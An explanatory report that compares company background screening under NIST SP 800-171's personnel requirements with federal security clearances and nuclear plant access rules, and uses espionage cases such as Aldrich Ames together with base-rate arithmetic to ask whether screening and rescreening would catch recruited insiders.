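NIST's case for withdrawing 3.9.1e depends on contractors following Revision 3 of SP 800-171, which now contains the rescreening requirement, but defense contractors don't have to follow that revision. Petronella Technology Group's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained* points out that a departmental order called a class deviation keeps the main defense cybersecurity clause on Revision 2, and that the CMMC regulation also bases Level 2 on Revision 2. Revision 2 has no rescreening requirement, and Level 3 does not add 3.9.1e. A defense contractor can therefore hold the highest CMMC certification without ever rescreening an uncleared employee.

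The department prepared for a change in April 2025 by publishing its values for the blanks in SP 800-171 Revision 3. According to CompliancePoint's *Organization-Defined Parameters for NIST 800-171 r3*, the value for 03.01.01, the requirement that takes the place of 3.9.2e, would have contractors disable inactive accounts within 90 days. In the 2025 alert *DoD Specifies Implementation Requirements for NIST 800-171 Cyber Standard*, the law firm Crowell & Moring took the values as a possible sign that the department would soon adopt Revision 3. DoD CIO's *CMMC Alignment* slides present the move as a matter for rulemaking. The Wiley alert of May 2026 reported that the department also intended further rulemaking to update CMMC to match the new enhanced catalog.

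If the department adopted the new baseline first, contractors at Level 3 would gain rescreening and keep 3.9.2e, the strongest combination of the available texts. If it adopted the new enhanced catalog first, and the final version matches the draft, they would lose 3.9.2e while their baseline still had neither rescreening nor the rule about significant risks. A civilian agency could create the same gap in a single contract by citing Revision 3 of SP 800-172 alongside Revision 2 of SP 800-171.

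## How does a company's own screening differ from a security clearance?

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may have access to classified information. Federal investigators look into the person's history, federal officials judge it against published criteria, and automated checks continue as long as the person stays cleared. A company that screens its staff under 3.9.1e does the work itself, using the records an ordinary employer can get.

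Engineers who handle only CUI usually have no clearance. If the Defense Department left 3.9.1e out of CMMC Level 3 because it thought clearances covered the people it worried about, it overlooked these engineers.

### Sponsorship

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. RAND, a policy research organization, divides federal vetting into six steps, beginning with a conditional job offer (and sponsorship, if the job involves classified information) and ending with enrollment in continuous vetting.

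A contractor's employee can get a clearance only if the government has also cleared the company. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the industrial security rule at 32 CFR Part 117, covers about 12,500 cleared contractor sites and companies overseen by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). A federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor each new company by asking the government to give the company access to classified information for a legitimate government purpose.

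The government then examines the company, including whether foreign owners or investors could influence its management. If they could, the company gets no classified information until it takes measures that satisfy the government. For defense work, the company also signs an agreement to follow the security rule and accept inspections. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice, for example when the company has no more work that requires classified information.

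The company puts forward individual employees only after that. It may request clearances only for people who need classified information for their work, and not for extra people to keep in reserve.

### The questionnaire and the investigation

Each nominee fills in Standard Form 86, which covers ten years of homes and jobs as well as foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and earlier investigations. Knowingly giving a false answer is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Someone who lies on a company's own form may lose the job, but usually hasn't committed a federal crime.

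The penalty may not worry a planted insider, who already risks a much longer sentence for espionage. But it gives prosecutors a charge they can prove without showing what the person did with the information.

The government is combining the three vetting forms it has used for more than 30 years into one. Officials had collected only a few hundred of the new forms by the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform.

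DCSA conducts most of the investigations and, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025), makes 85% of federal clearance decisions. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that DCSA runs around two million background investigations a year, though many are for jobs that involve no classified information.

The depth of a clearance investigation depends on the level of the clearance. At the prices DCSA (2025) set for the year beginning in October 2026, an agency outside the Defense Department pays $455 for a Tier 3 investigation, the usual kind for a Secret clearance, and $5,890 for a Tier 5, the kind for Top Secret. DCSA charges $424 for a single interview with someone who knows the applicant, so a $455 investigation has to consist mostly of record checks. If those checks raise a concern, DCSA can add an interview with the applicant for another $1,056.

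### The thirteen guidelines

An official called an adjudicator judges the results against Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (*SEAD 4*), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The directive provides one set of criteria for everyone who needs access to classified information or holds a sensitive position. According to the Department of Energy, it took effect in June 2017 and replaced guidelines from 1997.

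The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. As the Department of Defense's *DoD Security Specialist Course* teaches, each guideline has conditions that can disqualify a person and conditions that can mitigate the concern. Four of them bear most directly on recruitment:

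| Guideline | What can count against a person | What can mitigate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign influence | Ties to foreign relatives, friends or associates that raise the risk of pressure | The contact is casual and infrequent, or the person's ties to the United States are much stronger |
| Personal conduct | False answers, or conduct that exposes the person to blackmail | The person corrected the answer promptly, before anyone confronted them |
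| Finances | Unpaid debts, or wealth the person can't explain | A job loss, illness or divorce caused the debts and the person acted responsibly, or the money came from a legal source |
| Outside activities | Work for a foreign person or organization, or failure to report it | The work poses no conflict, or the person stopped when told that it did |

DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) describes a "whole-person concept", in which clearance adjudicators weigh all the reliable information about someone, favorable and unfavorable, past and present, rather than adding up points. They also consider how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, and how likely it is to recur. The government grants a clearance only if doing so is clearly consistent with national security, and adjudicators resolve any doubt against the applicant.

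A clearance adjudicator could apply guidelines on finances and outside activities to the valve engineer who received $24,000 from a consulting firm abroad. The adjudicator would also know what could excuse the payments, such as proof that the engineer was translating published standards. Even with that proof, the engineer's silence about the payments would raise a concern about personal conduct. Under 3.9.2e, the security manager has only the company's own definition of adverse information.

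A company can borrow from the security clearance guidelines because they are public, but copying the ones on psychological conditions or foreign relatives could violate discrimination law.

### How long it takes, and how many people fail

In the quarter that ended in June 2026, DCSA's investigations took an average of 57 days for moderate-risk positions, which include Secret clearances, and 82 days for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret. These averages cover every case, which the Performance Accountability Council had just started to count. Its old method left out the slowest 10% and gave averages of 49 and 67 days. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 40 and 60 days instead, with no explanation for the difference.

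The full process, from the first form to the final decision, includes more than the investigation. In the first three months of 2026, it took about 85 days for the fastest 90% of moderate-risk cases and 148 days for the fastest 90% of high-risk cases, compared with the council's targets of 40 and 75 days.

About 80% of people start work before the full investigation is finished, after an official makes a preliminary decision based on quick checks such as fingerprints. That figure comes from the roughly half of agencies that supplied data. During those first weeks, a planted insider using a false name has had to pass only the quick checks.

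Neither of the council's two documents includes denial or revocation rates, so readers can't use them to judge how strict the process is. Those rates wouldn't show how many spies the process stops, because people can also be denied for debts or drug use. Passing doesn't prove much either, since some of the most damaging American spies held clearances while they were spying.

### What cleared people must report

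Another directive, Security Executive Agent Directive 3, requires cleared people to keep the government informed. The Defense Department wrote the directive's requirements into the industrial security rule, so they apply to contractors' cleared staff. These employees must report foreign contacts and foreign travel, for example, and need approval before private trips abroad. They must report an activity before taking part in it or, if that isn't possible, as soon as they can afterwards.

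People with Top Secret access must also report any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. People with clearances must report warning signs in their colleagues, such as unexplained wealth or a refusal to follow security rules.

If the valve engineer had held a Top Secret clearance, the engineer would probably have had to report the $24,000 as money, as a foreign contact and as foreign business. If the engineer had hidden it, the government could have withdrawn the clearance for that alone.

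### Continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. An engineer with a Secret clearance could fall into serious debt in the second year, and investigators might not find out until the tenth. Continuous vetting replaces those reinvestigations with automated record checks that run all the time.

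The checks cover criminal records, credit, foreign travel, public records, links to terrorism and banks' reports of suspicious transactions. When a new record appears, the system creates an alert. An analyst confirms that the record belongs to the right person and is relevant, and an investigator may then gather more facts or interview the person. If the concern remains, an adjudicator applies the thirteen guidelines again and may suspend or revoke the clearance.

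In February 2026, DCSA extended an FBI service called Rap Back to more of the contractor workforce (DCSA, 2026). The FBI keeps a person's fingerprints after the initial check and sends a notice if police later arrest that person. In May, Smith (2026) reported that an updated questionnaire every five years would replace the old reinvestigations for contractors. DCSA stopped taking orders for nearly all periodic reinvestigations at the end of June.

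In December 2024, DCSA's director said roughly four million clearance holders were in continuous vetting (Defense One, 2025). About 948,000 people in the program work for contractors, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). The government is also enrolling people in positions of public trust that don't involve national security, and had enrolled 54% of them by June 2026. DCSA charges the Defense Department $94.80 per person per year, which includes decisions on the alerts, and charges other agencies $83.40, which does not.

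Following up on alerts takes more effort than searching databases. DCSA's backlog of investigations opened to resolve alerts grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter and took an average of 13 days to review each one, Jamison reports. The council rated the government's progress on managing risk as "poor" because of delays in improving continuous vetting, which has nonetheless found problems that nobody had reported.

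### Contesting a denial

A contractor's employee who faces a clearance denial or revocation can challenge it under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), which the department has since updated with the 2017 guidelines. The government first sends a written statement of reasons listing the facts and guidelines it relies on, and the employee has 20 days to answer. The employee can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, bring a lawyer, present evidence and question witnesses. Either side can take the judge's decision to an appeal board.

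Since the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, judges have rarely second-guessed the merits of a denial.

These protections are greater than most private employees have when their employer withdraws access. But the employer plays no part in the clearance decision. If the government revokes an engineer's clearance, the employer has to take the engineer off classified work, even if it thinks highly of them.

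### What a cleared contractor must report about its staff

The closest parallel to 3.9.2e is a cleared contractor's duty, under 32 CFR Part 117, to send the government adverse information that comes to its attention about a cleared employee. The contractor may not pass on rumor or innuendo. It must report even if the employee has already left, so it can't avoid reporting by accepting a resignation.

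The contractor must also report contacts that suggest a foreign intelligence service is trying to exploit a cleared employee, and any attempt to get classified information without authorization. If it learns of possible espionage or sabotage at one of its sites, it must report this to the FBI in writing.

Under 3.9.2e, a company has to protect its systems but doesn't have to tell anyone. The valve company would close the engineer's accounts and could keep the matter to itself. A cleared contractor with the same misdirected email would have to tell DCSA, which would decide whether the engineer kept the clearance. But Part 117 would not require the contractor to cut off the engineer's access to a folder of unclassified drawings. A contractor that holds both classified information and CUI needs both rules.

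A cleared contractor must have an insider-threat program run by a named senior official who holds a clearance. The official combines information from different departments, including human resources, security and IT. Program staff get special training, and all cleared employees learn the warning signs before they get access to classified information and again every year. The contractor must also monitor user activity on its classified computer systems.

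Such an official might have connected the scattered signs about the valve engineer. But Part 117 covers classified information, so it doesn't require a company to include the forty people who handle only CUI in its program, though doing so would be sensible.

### Nuclear power plants

The law requires some private employers to vet staff who see no classified information. Airports and ports do some of this vetting, and nuclear power plants have one of the most detailed systems. Under 10 CFR 73.56 (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*), a plant operator must vet anyone who will enter the plant's protected areas without an escort. The rule also covers anyone who could harm safety or security by computer, so a network administrator who never visits the plant needs the same approval.

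The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, sets the checks, and a "reviewing official" at the plant decides whether to trust the person. The operator has to:

- verify the person's identity, including the Social Security number
- ask past employers about the previous three years, and reach every employer from the most recent year
- review the person's full credit history
- speak to references who are neither close relatives nor members of the household
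- get the person's criminal history from the FBI by submitting fingerprints
- have a psychologist or psychiatrist assess the person with a standardized test

Applicants have a clinical interview if their test scores raise a concern or if the job is critical to safety or security. The NRC also lists drug and alcohol screening. The operator needs the person's signed consent before screening starts, and it drops the application of anyone who withdraws consent.

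A private company generally can't send employees' fingerprints to the FBI on its own initiative. Nuclear operators can because the Atomic Energy Act requires the check, and the NRC forwards the prints.

#### Checks after access

Plant workers also watch one another for worrying behavior. Under the behavioral observation program, everyone with access learns to recognize it, passes an exam, takes a refresher each year and must report concerns. If a report gives the reviewing official reason to doubt that someone is trustworthy or reliable, the official must withdraw that person's access while investigating.

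This is close to what 3.9.2e requires, but it also specifies who must act and what that person must do. Its threshold, "reason to doubt", is lower than the "reliable evidence" in NIST's newer baseline. Workers must promptly report an arrest or criminal charge, and the reviewing official must reconsider their access on the day the report arrives.

The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For people in sensitive jobs, such as security managers, reactor operators and network administrators, it repeats these checks every three years and the psychological assessment every five years. If a check is overdue, the operator must withdraw the person's access until it is complete. At least every 31 days, managers must also reapprove the list of people who can enter each of the plant's vital areas. A review like this would soon have removed the access of the technician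 who moved to purchasing but could still open the missile drawings.

#### Review of a denial

An operator that denies or withdraws access has to tell the person why, let them add information, and offer an impartial internal review by managers who weren't involved. The person has no access during the review. Other operators can see the denial, and none of them may let the person in, even with an escort, without completing the whole vetting process again. One operator's decision can therefore shut someone out of the entire industry after only an internal review, without a hearing before a judge.

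#### The 2026 proposal

The NRC may soon loosen these rules. Following an executive order to reduce regulatory burdens, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed in June to end the repeat credit checks and to excuse supervisors from a formal annual review of people they already see often. It would also let operators that join a government notification service such as Rap Back repeat criminal checks less often. The NRC extended the comment period in July. The proposal was probably still pending on October 28, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order.

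The NRC's reason for dropping repeat credit checks matters for 3.9.1e, because an agency that wanted rescreening might well choose a credit check. In the NRC's experience, a credit check is important before someone first gets access, but repeating it adds little. It found that criminal checks and the observation program were better at revealing later problems. However, the NRC's program mainly guards against sabotage and unreliable workers. Debt plays a larger part in recruitment for espionage, so the finding may not apply to a company worried about spies.

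### The three systems compared

| | Security clearance | Nuclear plant access | A company's own screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal authority | Executive orders, Directives 3 and 4, and 32 CFR Part 117 for contractors | Atomic Energy Act and 10 CFR 73.56 | Company policy or a contract clause such as 3.9.1e, within employment and privacy law |
| Who decides | A federal adjudicator | The plant's reviewing official | The company |
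| Records within reach | Law enforcement, intelligence, travel and bank-reporting records, credit reports, interviews | FBI criminal history, credit reports, past employers, references, psychological test | Court records, credit reports, past employers, references, public information |
| Standard of judgment | Clearly consistent with national security, with doubts resolved against the person | High assurance that the person is trustworthy and reliable | Whatever the company or its agency chooses |
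| Repetition | Constant automated checks and a new questionnaire every five years | Every five years, or three for sensitive jobs, plus constant observation by colleagues | None, unless the company or a contract adds it |
| Appeal | Written reasons, a hearing before a judge and an appeal board | Impartial review by the operator's management | Whatever the company offers, plus general legal rights |
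| Cost | For the Defense Department, $735 (Secret) or $6,240 (Top Secret), then about $95 a year | The operator pays for the checks, training and reviews | The company pays, and the cost depends on the depth |

A company could copy much of the nuclear column without a new law. It could train staff to report concerns, name a reviewing official, set a deadline for acting on a report, withdraw access when a check is overdue, and offer an internal review. The FBI check and the shared list of denials would be harder to copy, and the psychological test would raise legal problems.

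### What only the government or only the employer can see

According to DCSA's price list, an agency can order a check of the FBI's investigative files for $24, the Treasury's financial crime records for $10, or Interpol's records for $6. A private company can't buy these checks. The difference matters most for detecting illicit payments, because banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury and may not tell the customer that they have done so. If a foreign intelligence service paid an engineer through an American bank, the government might have a report that the employer would never see. The government's intelligence agencies may also learn from a source abroad that someone at a company is passing on secrets.

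The employer, however, knows what its staff do at work. No government database would show that the valve engineer had opened eleven drawings for an unrelated valve, extended two business trips or missed a promotion. For a cleared engineer, DCSA would learn these things only if somebody reported them.

The government shares little information with employers. A cleared employer learns whether the government considers an employee eligible, but it doesn't get the investigation file. LaToya Coleman, who heads enterprise security at the contractor MANTECH, told a federal advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. Jamison reports that Coleman asked DCSA to involve the companies' own security officers in resolving alerts. Those officers might already know a harmless explanation, or a fact that makes the alert more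 serious. DCSA says it has had trouble contacting some of the people the alerts concern, and their employers would usually know where to find them.

Nuclear operators have some of the information from both kinds of screening, since the same reviewing official receives the FBI record and the reports from colleagues. They don't get bank reports, travel records or anything from the intelligence agencies.

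### Why a company can't clear all its staff

A company cannot get security clearances for its staff just to protect its own trade secrets. The clearance system exists to protect the government's classified information, so no agency has grounds to sponsor a company without a contract or other government purpose that requires classified access.

The company can't pay for the service either, because DCSA's vetting customers are federal agencies, which order through formal interagency agreements. Many companies also employ foreign nationals, who generally can't hold a clearance, though the government grants them a limited form of access in rare cases.

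Winning one classified contract would let the valve company seek clearances for only some of its employees. If 30 of its 300 employees worked on a classified guidance system, the company could put those 30 forward for clearances. An engineer who worked only on the valves would remain uncleared, even with access to every valve drawing the company owns.

As a narrow exception, the Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for people at companies without a classified contract. It does this through a program that shares classified information with private operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The purpose is to brief them on threats, so the clearances tend to go to executives and security managers. The company would still have to rely on its own screening for the engineers and administrators who can open its most valuable files.

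## Would screening and rescreening catch a recruited insider?

A background check at hiring cannot reveal a recruitment that happens years later. In March 1962, the CIA gave a polygraph test to Aldrich Ames, a 20-year-old clerk. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. Ames admitted that he and a friend had once "borrowed" a liquor store's delivery bicycle while drunk. He passed, and investigators found nothing against him in police or credit records. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), Ames offered his services to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in April 1985, 23 years after that test, and spied until the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

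Rescreening closes this gap only if a check happens at the right time and covers something that the recruitment has changed.

### Americans who spied

Since 1992, the Defense Department has published studies of Americans who spied. The fourth, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 people and groups them by when they began spying. Herbig drew on press accounts, court records and books. She included people whom the FBI caught before they passed anything on, and some who defected or died before a trial, but she could not include spies who were never discovered.

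The table gives her main figures. The clearance row adds up her figures for the separate clearance levels, and the motives are each person's only or primary one.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruited by someone else | 49% | 36% | 41% |
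| Spied mainly for money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Spied mainly from divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Spied mainly from disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

About two-thirds of the 209 spies in the study held a clearance when they began spying, so they had already passed a deeper check than most companies can carry out. Clearance checks may still be useful, because people with clearances have access to most of the secrets worth stealing and the study doesn't count the people whom investigators turned away. The share of spies with clearances has fallen, partly because more cases involve export violations and other offenses that don't require access to classified information.

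Some spies would have escaped any check on employees because they relied on someone else's access. Of the 62 people without a clearance, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access to classified information.

Herbig counts people as recruited only if someone else made the first approach. A check at hiring is no more likely to reveal a future volunteer than a future recruit, so the distinction matters less to an employer than it may seem. The first approach often comes from someone who wouldn't look suspicious. Among the 27 people recruited since 1990, friends or relatives recruited 11.

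Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, now also rival money as a motive. Coercion, such as blackmail, was the main motive for five people who began before 1980 and for nobody after that. A credit check is therefore relevant to a smaller share of cases than it was in the 1980s, and a search for blackmail material is relevant to very few.

The longer someone spies, the more likely a periodic check is to happen during that time. Of the 155 people who passed information, 99 spied for less than five years. Suppose a company rescreens everyone every five years, and an employee starts spying at a random point in the cycle and continues for two years. The chance that a check falls within those two years, whether or not it detects the spying, is 40%. With a check every ten years, the chance is 20%, and with a yearly check it is 100%.

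Long spying careers may have declined less than Herbig's data show. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer, became a Cuban agent in 1983, but the FBI learned of her only in 2002, and the public in 2013. A spy who began in 2005 could still have been working undetected when the data ended.

### What the checks on Aldrich Ames found

The CIA investigated Ames again in February 1983. The investigator described him as a social drinker who could become a bit enthusiastic, and found no serious alcohol problem. A supervisor in Mexico City had recommended counseling for his drinking, but that warning didn't reach his next managers. Later that year he took a job with access to the CIA's operations involving Soviet intelligence officers around the world.

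His finances deteriorated after the check. He separated from his wife in October 1983, took on $33,350 of the couple's debts, and agreed to pay her another $12,600. He later said he first thought of spying between December 1984 and February 1985. A credit check in early 1985 might have shown the debts, but the KGB paid him $50,000 that May.

One review did reach a useful conclusion. When Ames told the CIA that he planned to marry a Colombian woman, the agency investigated her and found nothing damaging. Its counterintelligence staff still recommended moving him to a less sensitive job because he was marrying a foreign national. A senior official agreed, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no record that managers acted on the recommendation. Requirement 3.9.1e calls for this kind of reassessment of positions and access. If managers had acted promptly, Ames would have had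 fewer secrets to sell. Instead, in June 1985, he gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten important sources.

Ames took another routine polygraph in May 1986, about a year after he began spying. He reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had approached him. The examiner accepted an innocent explanation, asked again, and passed him. When the FBI studied the charts in 1993, it concluded that nobody had resolved the signs of deception, and it found others in his answers about disclosing classified material. But by then the FBI had reason to suspect Ames, and suspicion makes ambiguous charts easier to interpret.

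After 1986, the most useful evidence was Ames's visible spending. His colleagues in Rome talked about it, and a security officer raised it with the senior CIA officer there. But Ames had told people that his wife's family was rich, and nobody put the concern in his file.

### Kendall Myers and Ana Montes

Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers, an American academic, in the late 1970s and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He joined the State Department in 1985, and the government gave him a Secret clearance and later a Top Secret one while he was already a Cuban agent. He and his wife spied for about 30 years.

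Myers was a planted insider, so screening could in principle have found something when he applied. Herbig reports that the couple had made illegal trips to Cuba. But they took no money for their work, so a credit check or a search for unexplained wealth would have been the wrong test.

Ana Montes became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Velazquez, a friend from graduate school, recruited her in 1984, and the two traveled secretly to Cuba for training the next year. Montes spied for 17 years before her arrest in September 2001. Like Myers, she began her relationship with Cuban intelligence before she reached her most sensitive post, but the only people who knew about it had good reason to keep quiet.

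### Jim Nicholson and Edward Lee Howard

A routine polygraph did help catch Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer who trained the agency's recruits. He began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and did not pass the polygraph in October 1995. Investigators then watched him and examined his travel and finances, and they arrested him in November 1996.

Although the polygraph alone would not have justified an arrest, it gave investigators a reason to look at one person's records, which are much easier to verify than a polygraph chart. But Nicholson had spied for 16 months before the test and remained free for another 13. In that time he received more than $300,000 and gave Russia the names of all the CIA trainees he had worked with.

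Edward Lee Howard's case shows that screening can correctly flag someone and still end badly. The CIA hired Howard in 1981 and told him about some of its sources in the Soviet Union to prepare him for a post in Moscow. In 1983, he made damaging admissions during a polygraph, and the CIA abruptly dismissed him. He grew bitter and, from about January 1985, probably told the KGB what he remembered.

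A company that cuts off someone's access under 3.9.2e can't erase what the person remembers. If it handles the departure harshly, it may give them a motive to use that knowledge.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

When spies are rare, even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms. This low base rate (the share of people in the group who are spies) is the main mathematical obstacle to screening for them.

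The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people that includes 10 spies. It assumes a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the council thought likely in practice. An index of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest employee nine times out of ten. It does not mean that 90% of results are correct, because that percentage depends on how suspicious a chart has to look before the examiner fails someone.

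| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Honest employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Honest employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 20 |

Under the strict setting, the test wrongly fails 16% of the 9,990 honest employees, and investigators would have to clear about 200 of them for each spy they caught. Under the lenient setting, 99.5% of all results are correct, but an examiner who passed everyone without running a test would be right 99.9% of the time.

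A pass under the lenient setting is also very little evidence that an employee is not a spy. About 1 in 1,245 employees who pass is a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all those tested.

Spies are probably rarer than this among people with clearances. Herbig's group from 1990 to 2015 includes 37 people who held a clearance when they began spying. Even if the government caught only one spy in ten, there would have been about 370 over those 26 years. About four million people are now cleared, so the rate would be about 1 in 11,000. A company with a small staff and files that a foreign service badly wants could have a much higher rate, but nobody knows how much higher.

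The CIA ran into the false-alarm problem in 1988. The only investigator looking into its lost Soviet sources spent a year on an employee who was living far beyond their salary. The money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance, but the agency still removed the employee from sensitive operations. At the time, Ames was explaining his own wealth with a false story about his wife's family. The warning sign and the explanation were much the same in both cases, and only a proper financial investigation could have told them apart.

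The same investigator also reviewed 90 people in one CIA office and came up with 10 suspects. None of them had a known link to the losses, and the investigator reported "so many problem personalities...that no one stands out".

### Has polygraph research improved since 2003?

The National Research Council found 57 polygraph studies good enough to use, and all of them tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know what the person might have done and has to ask general questions. The council concluded that the polygraph performs well above chance on specific incidents but is not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees.

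Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed later research on the most common type of polygraph test and found that the quality of the research had changed little and that the council's main conclusions still stood. Supporters of the polygraph claim accuracy of 90% or more. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), published in the American Polygraph Association's journal, replies to one of the review's arguments.

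The dispute matters less for screening than it might seem. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* reports a mock-crime experiment in which examiners correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty people and 15 of 17 innocent ones, or 88% of each. At those rates, a test of the council's 10,000 employees would catch about 9 of the 10 spies and wrongly fail about 1,175 honest people. More than 99% of the people who failed would be honest.

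Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs on their staff, but the same arithmetic applies to credit checks, interviews, and software that scores employees for risk.

### Two insiders among 2,000 staff

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, two of whom are recruited insiders. Its background check flags half of the insiders and 2% of everyone else. These rates are invented, and a real check could do better or worse.

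On average, the check flags one of the two insiders and about 40 (2%) of the 1,998 honest employees. A flagged person therefore has about a 2% chance of being an insider, and the other insider has a clean result.

The company can narrow the group it checks, add a second check, or do both. The table assumes that both checks have the same error rates and that their errors are independent.

| Method | Insiders flagged, on average | Honest staff flagged | Share of flags that are right |
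| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check on all 2,000 | 1 | 40 | 2% |
| Two checks, counting anyone who fails either | 1.5 | 79 | 2% |
| Two checks, counting only people who fail both | 0.5 | 0.8 | 38% |
| One check on the 100 people with access to the key files, including both insiders | 1 | 2 | 34% |
| Two checks on those 100, counting only people who fail both | 0.5 | 0.04 | 93% |

#### Narrowing the access list

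Cutting the list from 2,000 people to 100 reduces the false flags from 40 to 2. But the flags become more reliable only because both insiders in the example are on the shorter list. If insiders were spread evenly among the staff, a list of 100 would contain 0.1 insiders on average, and still only about 2% of flags would be correct.

It is reasonable to expect foreign services to focus somewhat on recruiting people who can open the key files, because those people are more useful to them. The shorter list also leaves 1,900 people without direct access to those files, which helps even if recruitment isn't concentrated this way and the check doesn't work.

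#### Adding a second check

Requiring two failures gets rid of nearly all the false flags, but it cuts the chance of catching each insider from 50% to 25%. The company could instead use the first check only to decide whom to investigate, and make the second check much more accurate. Suppose a careful investigation confirms 90% of the insiders it examines and 1% of the honest employees. Of the 41 people flagged by the first check, it would confirm 0.9 insiders and 0.4 honest employees on average, so about 69% of the people it confirmed would be insiders.

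Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test, and recommended treating a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate. It found no serious research on combining several kinds of screening.

The checks also have to be independent. A credit report is almost the same check as an interview about debts, since an honest employee with large medical bills could look worrying in both. It has less in common with a review of which files the employee has opened.

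#### Repeating the check

If the check ran yearly and its errors were random, an insider who stayed for five years would have a 97% chance of being flagged at least once. About 190 honest employees would also be flagged at least once. But many errors are not random. If the check misses an insider because the money goes to an account abroad, it will probably miss the same insider next year. An employee with many foreign relatives could be falsely flagged every time.

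### Deterrence

Screening could be useful even if it rarely catches anyone, because some people may decide not to spy if they expect a check. Ames, who had last taken a polygraph in 1976, said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face another the following year.

This is one man's account, given after his arrest, and it suited him to suggest that the CIA could have prevented his crime. He also passed the test he said he would have feared. If his account is true, the test could have deterred him even though it couldn't catch him, but only if the CIA had announced it in advance.

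The National Research Council found no direct scientific evidence on whether polygraph tests deter people. Indirect evidence made some effect plausible, provided that people believe liars are likely to be caught and face serious consequences. The council also found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with a machine they mistake for one. It expected the effect to fade if people learned that a technique didn't work.

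Deterrence seems most promising for volunteers, who make up more than half of known American spies and can weigh the risk before contacting anyone. It is less promising for people like Myers, who saw spying for Cuba as an adventure in a good cause. Frequent, well-known checks should deter more people than a surprise check every ten years, but this is an inference from deterrence theory, and nobody has shown it for company background checks.

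Screening can also do harm. The council worried that polygraphs would drive skilled people away from national laboratories, and that officials who trusted the results too much would relax other precautions.

### False identities

The case for checks at hiring is strongest against planted insiders with false identities, because passport, university and employment records can contradict the lie. False alarms are also easier to resolve, because an honest applicant whose records don't match can usually produce a document or a reference.

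An earlier edition of the Defense Department study included 11 spies since 2000, according to The Washington Times (2008). Nine had clearances, and three of those nine concealed parts of their past, invented an identity or used false documents when they applied. ClearanceJobs' *Espionage in 2025 Wasn't Cold War Theater* (2026) cited disguised North Korean IT workers as evidence that a remote hire can be a way into a company.

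These cases show that the threat is real, and all three people got their clearances. There is little public evidence on how many impostors the checks stop.

### Debts and foreign ties

Screening can find circumstances that might make recruitment easier. Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209 spies Herbig studied, and Ames was in debt when he began spying, so there is some reason to look at finances. But people who spy for money are not necessarily in debt. Ames later called his debts "not a truly desperate situation", and many honest employees owe more.

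A credit check therefore makes more sense as a reason to offer help than as a way to find spies. A company that learned about an employee's debts could offer a loan or financial counseling, which would also help the many employees who would never sell secrets. There is no direct evidence that this prevents espionage, but a false alarm would do little harm.

Six of the 11 spies since 2000 had foreign relatives, close friends or business connections, but that means little unless we know how common such ties are among comparable people who didn't spy. Secrecy News, a publication on government secrecy, reported that 65% of the spies in the 2008 edition were native-born Americans.

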